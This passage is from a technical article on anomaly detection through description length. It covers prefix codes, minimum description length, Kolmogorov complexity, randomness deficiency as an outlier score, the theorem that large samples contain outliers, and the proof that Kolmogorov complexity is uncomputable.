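# Finding Anomalies by Description Length: Minimum Description Length, Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Uncomputability

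## Codes, programs and description length

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a data set, called anomalies or outliers, that do not fit the pattern of the rest. One family of methods measures this fit in bits. Data that share a pattern have a short joint description because the pattern needs stating only once, and an item that breaks the pattern lengthens the description more than the other items do. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data, but no program can compute this length in general. The practical alternative is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to choose the shortest description within a limited set of codes.

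A small example shows the accounting. Here are eight strings of eight bits each:

```
01100110   10111011   00010001   11001100
01110010   10011001   00100010   11101110
```

A plain listing of the eight strings takes 64 bits. In seven of them the second half repeats the first, but in the fifth, 01110010, it does not. Without the fifth string, we could state the rule and then list only the first half of each string, which takes 28 bits for the seven halves. Including the fifth string requires a way to mark exceptions. A simple one is to put a flag before every string, with 0 meaning that the next four bits are printed twice and 1 meaning that the next eight bits are printed as they are. Each regular string then takes 5 bits and the fifth takes 9, for a total of 44. The fifth string therefore adds 16 bits, twice its own length, whereas another regular string would have added only 4 to the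 original 28.

Stating the rule also takes bits. The flagged description saves 20 bits over the plain listing, so if the rule is longer than 20 bits, the listing is the better description and eight strings are too few to establish the pattern. With 800 strings in the same proportions, the saving would grow to 2,000 bits while the rule stayed the same length.

### Prefix codes and probabilities

Counting bits this way assumes that the reader can tell where one item ends and the next begins. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. The four-symbol code used here comes from Bédard (2025), *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, with probabilities added to match.

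| Symbol | Probability P | −log₂ P | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The stream 0111010110 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, which decodes to ADABC. The code needs no separators, because the reader recognises each symbol as soon as its last bit arrives.

Short codewords are a scarce resource. If 0 stands for A, then no other codeword can begin with 0, and half of all possible bit strings are gone. The Kraft inequality puts this exactly. A prefix code with codeword lengths l(x) exists if and only if

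Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all the items x that have a codeword. The proof treats each codeword as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A codeword of length l then claims an interval of width 2^(−l): the codeword 10 claims every number from 1/2 up to 3/4. Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, and widths that do not overlap cannot add up to more than 1. In the other direction, anyone who has lengths that satisfy the inequality can lay the intervals side by side, widest first, and read the codewords off their left-hand ends. For the four symbols the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the code uses up the whole budget.

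Prefix codes correspond to probability models. The numbers 2^(−l(x)) for a prefix code are positive and add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. In the other direction, any distribution P defines a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits. Probable items get short codewords, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Bédard derives −log₂ P(x) as the best length for an item with probability P(x) by minimising the average length under the Kraft constraint. The code in the table averages 1.75 bits per symbol if the probabilities are right, compared with 2 bits for a code with equal lengths. If the four symbols are in fact equally common, the same code averages 2.25 bits, so using the wrong model adds a quarter of a bit per symbol compared with the equal-length code.

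*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) sets out two conventions that follow from this. First, MDL needs only the lengths of codewords, and these can be fractions because encoding a long sequence as a single item loses at most one bit to rounding. Second, using a code does not require believing that a random process generated the data with the matching probabilities. The correspondence between codes and distributions is mathematical and holds even when no true distribution exists.

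In the example of the eight strings, the flag took one bit whether it marked a regular string or an exception. That length is optimal only if exceptions are as common as regular strings. If an exception is instead given probability 1/8, its flag takes 3 bits and the flag for a regular string takes 0.19. This better model of the data shortens the total description from 44 bits to 40.3. It also makes the outlier stand out more, because the odd string now takes 11 bits while each of the others takes 4.19.

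Many models, including language models, predict the next symbol from the symbols so far instead of assigning a probability to a whole item directly. Arithmetic coding, which Pasco and Rissanen introduced in 1976, turns any such predictor into a lossless compressor. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, describe it as narrowing an interval. The coder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1, divides them among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes, and repeats. In an example from *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ* (2011), the message is ABA and the predictor gives its three letters the probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. The final interval runs from 1/6 to 5/24, a width of 1/24, and a decoder with the same predictor can recover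 all three letters from 0.1875, a number inside it. The message can be encoded in six binary digits, 001100, while −log₂(1/24) is about 4.6. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give a general upper bound of −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits on the code length for any item x. Because P(x) is the product of the next-symbol probabilities, −log₂ P(x) is the sum of the predictor's losses on the symbols, and the bound adds the two extra bits only once for the whole message. In actual compression, the encoder and decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities. Adler and Tang built their method because tiny rounding differences between machines can garble everything that follows. An anomaly detector avoids this problem because it needs only the code length and never decodes anything.

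### Programs as descriptions

A code built from a probability model captures only the regularity that the model can express. Bédard illustrates this with the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Their frequencies look uniform, so a code based on the frequencies of single digits, or of blocks of digits, needs at least log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit, or more than 33 billion bits in total. But a program of a few lines can generate the same digits by summing a series for π.

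Kolmogorov complexity allows every such program as a description. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can simulate any other computer when it receives a suitable program. Then

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U prints x and halts.

The conditional version K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given y. It exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, since a program can ignore y, and it is much smaller than K(x) when y contains most of the information in x. In the standard modern definition, the programs form a prefix code, so K is a code length and satisfies the Kraft inequality.

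The definition contains no probabilities, which Kolmogorov considered an advantage. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) quotes his argument that a probabilistic measure suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply it to the information in a novel, which is not a draw from any known population of novels. Outliers raise the same difficulty because each is a single object, often one of a kind, and the distribution of such objects is usually unknown.

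K(x) seems to depend on the choice of machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a program that makes U simulate V. Placing this simulator in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that prints x on U. The new program is longer than the original by the length of the simulator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Grünwald and Vitányi apply it to LISP and Java, where the constant depends on the lengths of a Java-to-LISP compiler and a LISP-to-Java compiler.

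A compiler's length is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it can dominate the measured complexity of short data. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) says the problem arises for strings shorter than the universal machine's own description, which is typically hundreds to thousands of bits, and credits Kolmogorov himself with noticing it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given string there is some machine on which that string has minimal complexity. In Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a deliberately tiny universal language, K(x) is at most the length of a standard prefix code for x plus 338 bits. That bound is tight for a long file but useless for one of the eight-bit strings above.

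The constant matters especially in outlier detection, which compares items with one another. Changing the machine can raise K(x) by c and lower K(y) by c, so the difference between them can shift by as much as 2c. If the items are log lines or table rows of a few hundred bits, changing the machine may reverse their ranking by strangeness. Under the theorem, only differences that are large compared with the constant are meaningful regardless of the machine.

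### Most strings have no short description

Compressible strings are rare because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 2, more than three quarters of strings cannot be shortened by more than two bits. Grünwald notes that the chance of coin tosses producing a string compressible by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The proof depends only on each description determining what it describes, so it holds for any code.

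This is why a saving in bits counts as evidence. A description that is 20 bits shorter than the data places the data in a very small and special subset of the possible outcomes, and luck is a poor explanation for that. The code has to be fixed before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone can design a code that gives the observed string the codeword 1. Grünwald warns against doing this. A detector whose rules were tuned on the items it is meant to judge loses part of the guarantee.

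The count also shows that a long description does not make an item anomalous. Nearly every string is incompressible, so in a collection of coin-toss records an incompressible record is ordinary, and a record of all zeros would be strange. Whether an item is an outlier depends on the description that fits the other items.

### Two-part codes and MDL

The description of the eight strings had two components, a rule and then the strings encoded with the rule's help. In general a two-part code states a model, or hypothesis, H and then the data D given H, with total length

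L(H) + L(D|H).

The MDL principle is to choose the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). For a probabilistic model, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so a better fit makes L(D|H) shorter. A richer model usually fits better, but it takes more bits to specify, which makes L(H) longer. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors to encode, but its coefficients take more bits to encode than the errors did.

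A worked comparison needs only a short binary string, here one of 31 bits:

```
0000000001111111000000011111111
```

Suppose both sides know the length. One candidate is a plain listing. Another is a biased coin, which treats the bits as independent and has one parameter, the number of 1s. A first-order Markov chain lets the probability of a 1 depend on the previous bit, so it has two parameters. A second-order chain uses the previous two bits and has four. Each parameter is a frequency that can be stated as a count between 0 and 31, which takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The chains also need their opening bits listed literally, one bit for the first-order chain and two for the second-order chain. All four candidates need the same two bits to identify which one is in use, so the table omits those bits.

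| Model | L(H) | L(D\|H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain listing | 0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Biased coin | 5 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| First-order Markov chain | 10 | 14.9 | 24.9 |
| Second-order Markov chain | 20 | 15.2 | 35.2 |

The string has 16 zeros and 15 ones, so the coin has almost no bias and the 5 bits for its parameter are wasted. The first-order chain does much better because the long runs make the next bit easy to predict. Of the 16 bits that follow a 0, only two are 1s, and of the 14 that follow a 1, only one is a 0. The chain's parameters take 10 bits but shorten the encoded data by 16. The second-order chain captures no further regularity and needs two more parameters. Without the L(H) column, the comparison would favor a chain that looks back 30 bits, which can fit any string perfectly by taking the preceding bits as its starting state and assigning the last bit probability 1.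 MDL rejects this chain because its starting state alone is as long as a plain listing of those 30 bits.

The weakness is in L(H), because the data have one natural code once the model is fixed, but the models themselves can be coded in many ways. Grünwald calls the choice between these codes problematic. The 5-bit parameters above use more bits than necessary. A frequency estimated from n observations is uncertain by about 1/√n, so it only needs to be stated to that precision, which takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits per parameter plus a constant. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that two-part codes are in general not the shortest universal codes, which are codes that do nearly as well as the best member of a class even when the best member isn't known in advance. Another reasonable code for the parameters could change the six-bit margin between the chain and the plain listing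 by several bits, so that margin is suggestive at most, but a margin of hundreds of bits would hold under any reasonable choice.

Ray Solomonoff (1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966, 1969) independently proposed program length as a measure of complexity. According to Bédard, Solomonoff was motivated by induction, Kolmogorov by information and Chaitin by randomness. In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton published the minimum message length principle, a close relative of MDL with a Bayesian philosophy. Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov complexity when he developed the principle. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. Vitányi and Li (2008) say in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that Solomonoff's approach inspired him, but Grünwald reports that Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work at the time and drew on Kolmogorov's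 1965 paper and Hirotugu Akaike's method of model selection.

Vitányi and Li also state a version of MDL that uses Kolmogorov complexity for both terms and chooses the H that minimises K(H) + K(D|H). They derive it from Bayes's rule. The most probable hypothesis given the data is the one that minimises −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H), and if the prior P(H) is unknown, it can be based on program length, which gives simple hypotheses more weight at the start. This ideal MDL allows every program, both as a model and as a way of encoding the data. Practical MDL uses only a class of codes, such as Markov chains or polynomials, narrow enough that a computer can always find the shortest description the class allows. As Grünwald says, some regular sequences will therefore always look random under practical MDL. For example, no Markov chain of modest order compresses the digits of π.

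The restriction can also hide outliers that are unusually simple. A fair-coin model assigns every 31-bit string a code length of 31 bits, including the string of 31 zeros. More generally, Vitányi and Li note that a code built from probabilities alone does not separate the regular members of a population from the random ones. Detecting such an outlier therefore requires comparing its code length with the length of its shortest possible description, as randomness deficiency does.

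Description length makes the words "consistent" and "outlier" measurable. Data are consistent when one short model H covers them, so that L(H) plus the length of all the items encoded under H is well below the total length when each item is described separately. The number of bits saved measures how consistent they are. An item is an outlier when the model saves bits on the other items but not on it. In the ideal version, with y standing for the rest of the data, K(x|y) is far below K(x) for an ordinary item x and close to K(x) for an outlier. A set of coin-toss strings yields no saving, so by this test it has no outliers. Among the eight strings, the rule with one-bit flags shortened the description of each regular string from 8 bits to 5 and lengthened that of 01110010 to 9.

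## Randomness deficiency, the ideal measure of an outlier

A fair-coin model gives a string of 1,000 zeros the same code length as any other string of 1,000 bits, although a very short program prints it. Randomness deficiency measures the gap between an item's code length under a model and the length of its shortest program when the machine already has the model. For an item x and a computable model P, it is

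δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P).

Under the fair coin, the string of zeros has a deficiency of 1,000 bits minus a small constant. Most strings have a deficiency near zero, because no program much shorter than 1,000 bits prints them. The deficiency is never far below zero, because a program can always use the code built from P, so K(x|P) exceeds −log₂ P(x) by at most a constant. An item is typical of P when its deficiency is close to zero and an outlier when it is large.

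### The false-alarm bound

The Kraft inequality determines how much evidence a given deficiency provides. Suppose that x has a deficiency of at least k bits. Rearranging the definition gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) · 2^(−K(x|P)).

Now add up both sides over all items with a deficiency of at least k. The left side becomes the total probability of those items. The right side becomes 2^(−k) times a sum of terms 2^(−K(x|P)), and by the Kraft inequality that sum is at most 1. Hence

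P(δ(x) ≥ k) ≤ 2^(−k).

If P is the right model, fewer than one item in a thousand reaches 10 bits and fewer than one in a million reaches 20. The derivation assumes nothing about the form of P, so a threshold of 20 bits has the same meaning for strings, graphs and measurements. The bound on false alarms also holds exactly on every universal machine, though the choice of machine can change which items score high.

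### E-values and universality

Statisticians usually express surprise as a p-value, a number that falls to ε or below with probability at most ε when the model is right. An e-value is a different kind of evidence: a non-negative score whose average under the model is at most 1. One can read it as the payout of a bet that costs one unit. If the model is right, nobody profits from the bet on average, so a payout of 1,000 is strong evidence against the model. The quantity 2^δ(x) is an e-value, because its average under P is

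Σ P(x) · 2^(δ(x)) = Σ 2^(−K(x|P)) ≤ 1.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) builds its theory of outliers on this form. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative score with an average of at most 1 reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε, so the reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value. The reciprocal of a p-value is not generally an e-value, and converting a p-value into an e-value weakens the evidence.

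In return, e-values are easy to combine. Suppose an analyst has 1,024 of them, each sensitive to a different kind of anomaly. Their average is also an e-value, and it is at least 1/1,024 of the largest one, so the analyst loses at most 10 bits of evidence and does not have to decide beforehand which test to trust. Unequal weights also work if they add up to at most 1, and the loss for a test with weight w is then at most log₂(1/w) bits.

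Randomness deficiency extends this idea to every test that is computable from below, which means that a program can approach the score through ever higher lower bounds. (The usual term is lower semicomputable.) The deficiency itself has this property, because a longer search can turn up shorter programs for x and thereby raise the score. To see why it is universal, note that any e-value Λ can be written as a ratio Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) = Λ(x)P(x) adds up to at most 1 over all items. Each such test is in effect a bet that x came from Q instead of P. A program that contains a description of Q can print x in about −log₂ Q(x) further bits, so

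δ(x) ≥ log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)) − K(Q|P) − c,

where c does not depend on x or Q. The left side therefore matches the evidence from any rival test, minus the length of a description of that test. In this sense the deficiency dominates all other semicomputable e-values.

The guarantee weakens as the subtracted term, K(Q|P), grows. A test for too many ones or unusually long runs takes few bits to describe, so it keeps nearly all its strength. If Q is a neural network with millions of tuned parameters, K(Q|P) may be millions of bits, and the inequality then guarantees nothing about an ordinary log line. Universality is therefore a weak property only for complicated tests on short records.

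According to *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014), Per Martin-Löf introduced both universal tests and randomness deficiency in a single 1966 paper. His tests bound probabilities, as p-values do, while Leonid Levin's 1976 tests bound averages. The formula for δ above is Levin's version. *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) constructs a universal test of Levin's kind by listing the candidate functions and adding them up with weights 2^(−n). This works because, if a candidate's average exceeds 1, a program can detect it in finite time. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, extends the result to uncomputable models, with one universal test that takes the model as an input.

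### A likely value can be an outlier

If a measurement has a standard normal distribution and is recorded to 40 binary places, zero is its most probable value, but the probability of zero is only about 0.4 · 2^(−40), which gives a code length of 41.3 bits. A program that prints 0 has a small constant length, so the deficiency of an exact zero is about 41 bits minus that constant. The value 0.613748260915 has a similar probability, but a program that prints it has to contain its digits. That takes about as many bits as the model's code, so the deficiency is close to zero.

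The usual score for a normal distribution, distance from the mean, misses the exact zero because the probability of a distance of at least 0 is 1, which is no evidence of an anomaly. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that such scores require the analyst to choose the relevant feature in advance, although sometimes one knows what makes an observation abnormal only after seeing it. They give the example of a broken transmission line that makes every sensor report the same idle value. The exact agreement between the readings has a very short description, even though each reading may be unremarkable by itself.

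The deficiency also covers the outliers that the ordinary score was designed for. For a value z standard deviations from the mean, recorded at fixed precision, Ebtekar and colleagues derive the lower bound

δ(x) ≥ 0.72 z² − 2 log₂ |x − μ|,

up to a constant, where 0.72 is half of log₂ e and the standard deviation is held fixed. With a standard deviation of 1 and a value ten standard deviations out, this gives about 65 bits. The squared distance z² is itself an e-value, since its average is 1, but at the same point it is only 100, or less than 7 bits.

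### Long codes and short codes

Many compression-based detectors flag the items that compress worst. Randomness deficiency appears to do the opposite. It subtracts K(x|P), so an item scores high when its shortest description is unexpectedly short. Ebtekar and colleagues resolve the conflict using strings of independent bits.

Suppose each of 1,000 bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Under this model, a 1 takes 3.32 bits to encode and a 0 takes 0.15. The table compares the string's code length under the model with its length under a code fitted to its own frequency of ones. The second length estimates K(x|P) for a string with no other regularity.

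| Number of ones | Bits under P | Bits by own frequencies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 215 | 141 | 74 |
| 100 | 469 | 469 | 0 |
| 200 | 786 | 722 | 64 |

The string with 200 ones is harder to compress than a typical string by any method, since its shortest description grows from 469 bits to about 722. But its code length under P grows even more, from 469 to 786, and the difference of 64 bits is the deficiency. With 20 ones both lengths shrink, and the shortest description shrinks more. An unusually long description therefore also implies a positive deficiency in this model. More generally, for m bits of which a fraction q are ones, the difference is m times the relative entropy between q and the model's probability p:

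m · [q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

These figures leave out logarithmic terms. A complete code can state the number of ones in 10 bits and then give the string's position in the list of all strings with that many ones. For 200 ones, the position takes 717 bits, so the total is 727 bits and the deficiency is at least 59 bits, up to the usual constant. For 20 ones, the same calculation gives at least 67 bits. The exact probability of 200 or more ones is about 2^(−68), and that of 20 or fewer is about 2^(−77). The complete code therefore falls nine or ten bits short of a test designed for the number of ones, which is roughly the number of bits needed to state that number.

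A detector that ranks strings by code length under P alone would flag the string with 200 ones but rate the one with 20 as more normal than a typical string. It would rate the string of 1,000 zeros, at 152 bits, as the most normal of all because it is the single most probable outcome, even though its deficiency is about 152 bits minus a constant. Code length alone is also poorly calibrated. Each typical string has an extremely low probability, 2^(−469), but there are so many of them that together they have nearly all the probability.

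The resolution depends on the bits being independent, because a long code is strong evidence of an anomaly only when the model makes long codes rare. A different source might print 1,000 zeros 99% of the time and 1,000 fair coin tosses the other 1%. Its average code length is about 10 bits. A string of coin tosses has a code length of 1,007 bits, a hundred times the average, but its shortest description also takes about 1,000 bits. Its deficiency is therefore only about 7 bits, which is the right amount of evidence for an event that happens once in a hundred draws.

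Outliers in a finite set have short descriptions for another reason. Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, observe that a program can identify an item by generating the set and then giving the item's rank in a list sorted by strangeness. If the set and the sorting rule are simple, the strangest item needs only the rank 1, so its complexity must be low. The converse need not hold, since a simple item may rank near the middle. The argument fails for a set of random numbers, because generating such a set takes many bits.

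### Tracing an anomaly to its cause

In a connected system, one fault can produce many strange readings. Ebtekar and colleagues use randomness deficiency to find the part that failed. They assume a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a mechanism for each variable, which is the probability distribution of that variable given its direct causes. For a cause x and an effect y, the conditional deficiency is

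δ(y|x) = −log₂ P(y|x) − K(y|x, P_{Y|X}),

where P_{Y|X} is the mechanism that produces y from x. Their main theorem is that the joint deficiency is the sum of the deficiencies of the mechanisms, up to a constant:

δ(x₁, …, xₙ) = δ(x₁|causes of x₁) + … + δ(xₙ|causes of xₙ).

If only one term is large, the corresponding mechanism is the root cause. No variable in the network can then have a deficiency much larger than that term, so a weak outlier cannot cause a strong one.

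Scoring each variable separately would give misleading results. Let X₁ be a standard normal variable, let X₂ = 2X₁ + noise, and let X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + noise, with standard normal noise in both equations. Suppose X₁ is 0, a fault pushes X₂ to 10, and X₃ follows it to −10. The variances of X₂ and X₃ are 5 and 3, so the leading terms of their scores, 0.72 z², are about 14 and 24 bits. Scored separately, the effect, X₃, looks more anomalous than its cause, X₂. (Ebtekar and colleagues print variances of 3 and 2 for this example, which do not follow from their equations, but the ordering is the same.) Given X₁, however, X₂ is ten standard deviations from its expected value, which gives a score of 72 bits and identifies the faulty mechanism.

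The theorem requires the mechanisms to be algorithmically independent. Given a variable's direct causes and its mechanism, knowing the earlier variables or the other mechanisms must not shorten the variable's description. The paper gives an example that violates this condition. Let x be a random string of d bits, and let the mechanism produce y by flipping the bits of x wherever a fixed random string x₀ has a 1. If x equals x₀, then y is all zeros. The input is typical of its distribution and the mechanism worked correctly, so both terms of the sum are about zero, yet the pair has a deficiency of about d bits. The anomaly is the match between input and mechanism. An independent source would almost never produce this match, but a person who knows the mechanism can choose such an input on purpose. The decomposition therefore suits accidental faults better than deliberate attacks.

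Ebtekar and colleagues tested the idea with the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. They used a chain of four variables, each equal to the previous one plus a random number between 0 and 1 with ten decimal digits. In each run they picked one variable at random and set all but one digit of its random number to zero. If the previous value is 1.4820957316 and the corrupted number is 0.3000000000, the next value is 1.7820957316, which differs from the previous value in only one digit. They estimated K(x_j|x_{j−1}) as the compressed length of the two values together minus that of the earlier value alone, and picked the variable with the smallest estimate as the corrupted one. This method was right in all 100 runs, while random guessing would be right in about 25.

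The test is a toy case with a known causal diagram and exactly one fault. The uniform random numbers made −log₂ P the same for every variable, so only the compressed lengths mattered. The fault also produced repeated digits, the kind of regularity that Lempel-Ziv is designed to find. Still, scoring each value separately would miss the anomaly, since each value looks ordinary alone and only its relation to the previous value is strange. The paper presents its contribution as purely conceptual and does not propose a detector for practical use.

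### When a model fits a single string

So far the model P has been given, but it must also be chosen, and a poor model makes ordinary items look like outliers. Vitányi (2003), in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions*, gives the example of a fair coin that happens to land heads every time. Concluding from this record that the coin is fair would be correct but unjustified. The aim is to find a model under which the data are typical, whether or not that model is the true cause.

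In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this for one string at a time. His models are finite sets of strings that contain x, and the deficiency of x in a set S is log₂|S| − K(x|S). The structure function gives the size of the smallest such set that a program of at most α bits can list:

h_x(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

The string with 200 ones shows how the function behaves, assuming that its length is known and the ones are in random positions. With almost no bits for the model, the best available set is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and h_x is 1,000. Ten bits are enough to state the number of ones, which shrinks the set to the strings with exactly 200 ones and lowers h_x to 717. After that, no regularity remains, and a larger model can only copy individual bits of x. Each further bit halves the set, until at about 727 bits it contains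 only x.

The sum α + h_x(α) can never fall much below K(x), because the model and the position of x within the set together describe x. In the example, the sum first reaches this lower limit at α = 10. Vitányi calls a shortest program for the set at that point the minimal sufficient statistic. It contains all the regularity in the string and none of the noise. The set containing only x also reaches the limit, and x is perfectly typical of it, but that model includes all the noise. So a small deficiency indicates a good model only if the model is simple.

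A model fits x at complexity α if no other set of that complexity gives x a noticeably smaller deficiency. Vitányi reports a theorem, proved with Nikolai Vereshchagin, that the smallest achievable deficiency is

β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to logarithmic terms. For the example it is 1,000 − 727 = 273 bits when the model is the set of all strings, and about zero once the model includes the number of ones. The theorem matters because a program can approach h_x through ever lower upper bounds but cannot approach β_x from either side. Searching for the smallest set of a given complexity, or for the shortest two-part code, therefore leads to a well-fitting model without any measurement of the fit. The result holds for each individual string, and it holds even when no model in the class generated the data.

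The theorem also shows a problem with the ideal form of MDL that chooses the H with the smallest K(H) + K(D|H). For a string of n zeros, a fair coin and a coin that always gives 0 are both simple models, and a short program can print the string given either one. The two totals are therefore nearly equal, and this criterion gives no reason to prefer the second coin, even though the string has a deficiency of about n bits under the fair coin. Vitányi avoids the problem by replacing K(D|H) with the model's own code length for the data, −log₂ P(x), which is n bits for the fair coin and 0 for the other.

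Some strings fit no simple model. Vitányi describes strings of n bits that have a deficiency of about √n in every set of complexity below roughly n. For a string of a million bits, the deficiency is about 1,000 bits under every model much simpler than the string. He calls such strings negatively random, and calls strings that are typical of a simple process positively random. Epstein (2018), in *All Sampling Methods Produce Outliers*, uses the result that strings without a simple model must contain a lot of information about the halting sequence, an infinite list of which programs eventually stop. No program can compute that list, and a program that uses random numbers is very unlikely to produce much information about it.

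### Every large sample contains outliers

The same reasoning applies to whole samples. Epstein defines a sampling method as a program, possibly using random numbers, that receives a number N and outputs N different items. He proved in 2018 that a large sample can consist entirely of typical items only if it contains much information about the halting sequence. Epstein (2023), in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, gives a shorter proof and a stronger bound. For every computable sampling method and every computable sequence of models, there is a constant c such that a sample of 2^n items satisfies

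probability(largest deficiency > n − k − c) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2^k)

for all n and k. With n = 20 and k = 3, a sample of about a million items contains one with a deficiency above 17 − c bits, with a probability of at least 99.93%. The method need not draw its items from the model, and its programmer may even have tried to avoid outliers.

The proof finds a set S of strings that is improbable under the model but likely to contain an item from the sampler. If we put each possible string into S at random with probability M/N, then S has probability M/N under the model on average. A sample of N different strings misses S entirely with probability (1 − M/N)^N, which is less than e^(−M). By Markov's inequality, at least one choice of S has probability at most 2M/N under the model and also contains an item from the sampler with probability above 1 − 2e^(−M). Since the sampler and the model are both computable,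 a search can find such a set, and the program for the search is a short description of it. Because S is improbable and has a short description, a program can print any item in S using about log₂(N/2M) fewer bits than the item's code length under the model. Setting N = 2^n and M = 2^k gives the theorem.

*Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (Epstein, 2022) extends the result to uncomputable sampling methods that contain only a finite amount of information about the halting sequence. It also applies the result to physical observations using Levin's independence postulate, which implies that nature offers no easy access to such information. On this basis, *On the Existence of Anomalies, The Reals Case* (Epstein, 2023) concludes that every sequence of observations in nature contains outliers. This conclusion is less certain than the theorem about programs because the postulate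 is an unprovable assumption about the physical world.

The theorem implies that removing outliers from data never produces a sample that is clean in the ideal sense. A program that draws and filters items until N remain is itself a sampling method, so its output contains outliers too. A more elaborate filter can make the constant c larger, which weakens the guarantee for small samples. But c does not grow with N, while the guaranteed deficiency grows by one bit each time the sample doubles.

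A sensible alarm threshold therefore depends on the sample size. By the false-alarm bound, N items drawn from the model include on average at most N · 2^(−k) with a deficiency of k bits or more. Among a million records, one at 20 bits is unremarkable and is not evidence of an error or a foreign source, while one at 60 bits would be extraordinary. A working detector may also find no outliers in a sample that must contain some. The trap set in the proof comes from an exhaustive search, and its members need not share any feature that a person or a practical compressor would recognise. A data set can therefore be called clean only relative to a particular test.

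## Why the shortest description cannot be computed

To score an item by randomness deficiency, a detector needs the length of the item's shortest program. The obvious way to find it is to try every program that could be the shortest. There are finitely many of these, because a string x of n bits always has a program only slightly longer than n bits, which contains x literally. We would run them all and take the shortest one that prints x and halts.

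The difficulty is that some programs keep running. Suppose a 400-bit program has printed x, and a 350-bit program is still running after a year. K(x) is at most 350 if the second program eventually prints x and halts, but that program has no bearing on K(x) if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. The 350-bit program might be searching for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers and set to print x when it finds one, so K(x) may depend on whether the conjecture is true.

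This shows that the obvious method fails, but it doesn't rule out a method that finds the length without running the programs. The proof that no method works is based on a paradox.

### The Berry argument

Bertrand Russell published the paradox in 1908 and credited it to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, state it in bits, using the first binary string that no description shorter than 1,000 bits identifies. Their sentence defining this string has 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits per character, so it identifies the string in fewer than 1,000 bits, which is a contradiction. The word "description" is too vague to show what went wrong. If we replace descriptions with programs, the contradiction refutes the assumption that some program computes K.

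Suppose there is a subroutine that returns K(x) for every x. Then the following program finds the first string with a complexity of at least m:

```
for each string x, shortest first:
    if K(x) ≥ m, print x and halt
```

The search always succeeds, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than m bits and each prints at most one string. But the search program is itself short. It consists of the subroutine and the loop, which together have some fixed length c, and the number m. Writing m in binary with a 0 before each digit and a 1 at the end, so that the machine knows where the number stops, takes at most 2 log₂ m + 3 bits. (More economical markings bring this close to log₂ m.) Therefore

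m ≤ K(x) ≤ 2 log₂ m + 3 + c,

which is false for large m. If the subroutine and the loop take 10,000 bits, we can choose m = 20,000, which has 15 binary digits. The search program is then 10,031 bits long, and it prints a string that no program shorter than 20,000 bits can print. A longer subroutine would only move the contradiction to a larger m.

According to Vitányi's *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Kolmogorov stated the result without proof in 1965, and Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published perhaps the first written proof in 1970. Vitányi also gives a stronger result about partial computable functions, whose programs may run forever on some inputs. If such a function is defined on infinitely many strings, it must differ from the complexity on at least one of them. The proof restricts the search above to an infinite set of strings on which the program halts.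 So a program that is correct whenever it returns an answer can give the exact complexity of only finitely many strings. This applies even to strings made up entirely of zeros. Their complexity is that of their length, up to a constant, and some very large lengths, such as 2 to the power 2^100, have unusually short programs.

### Upper bounds without a stopping time

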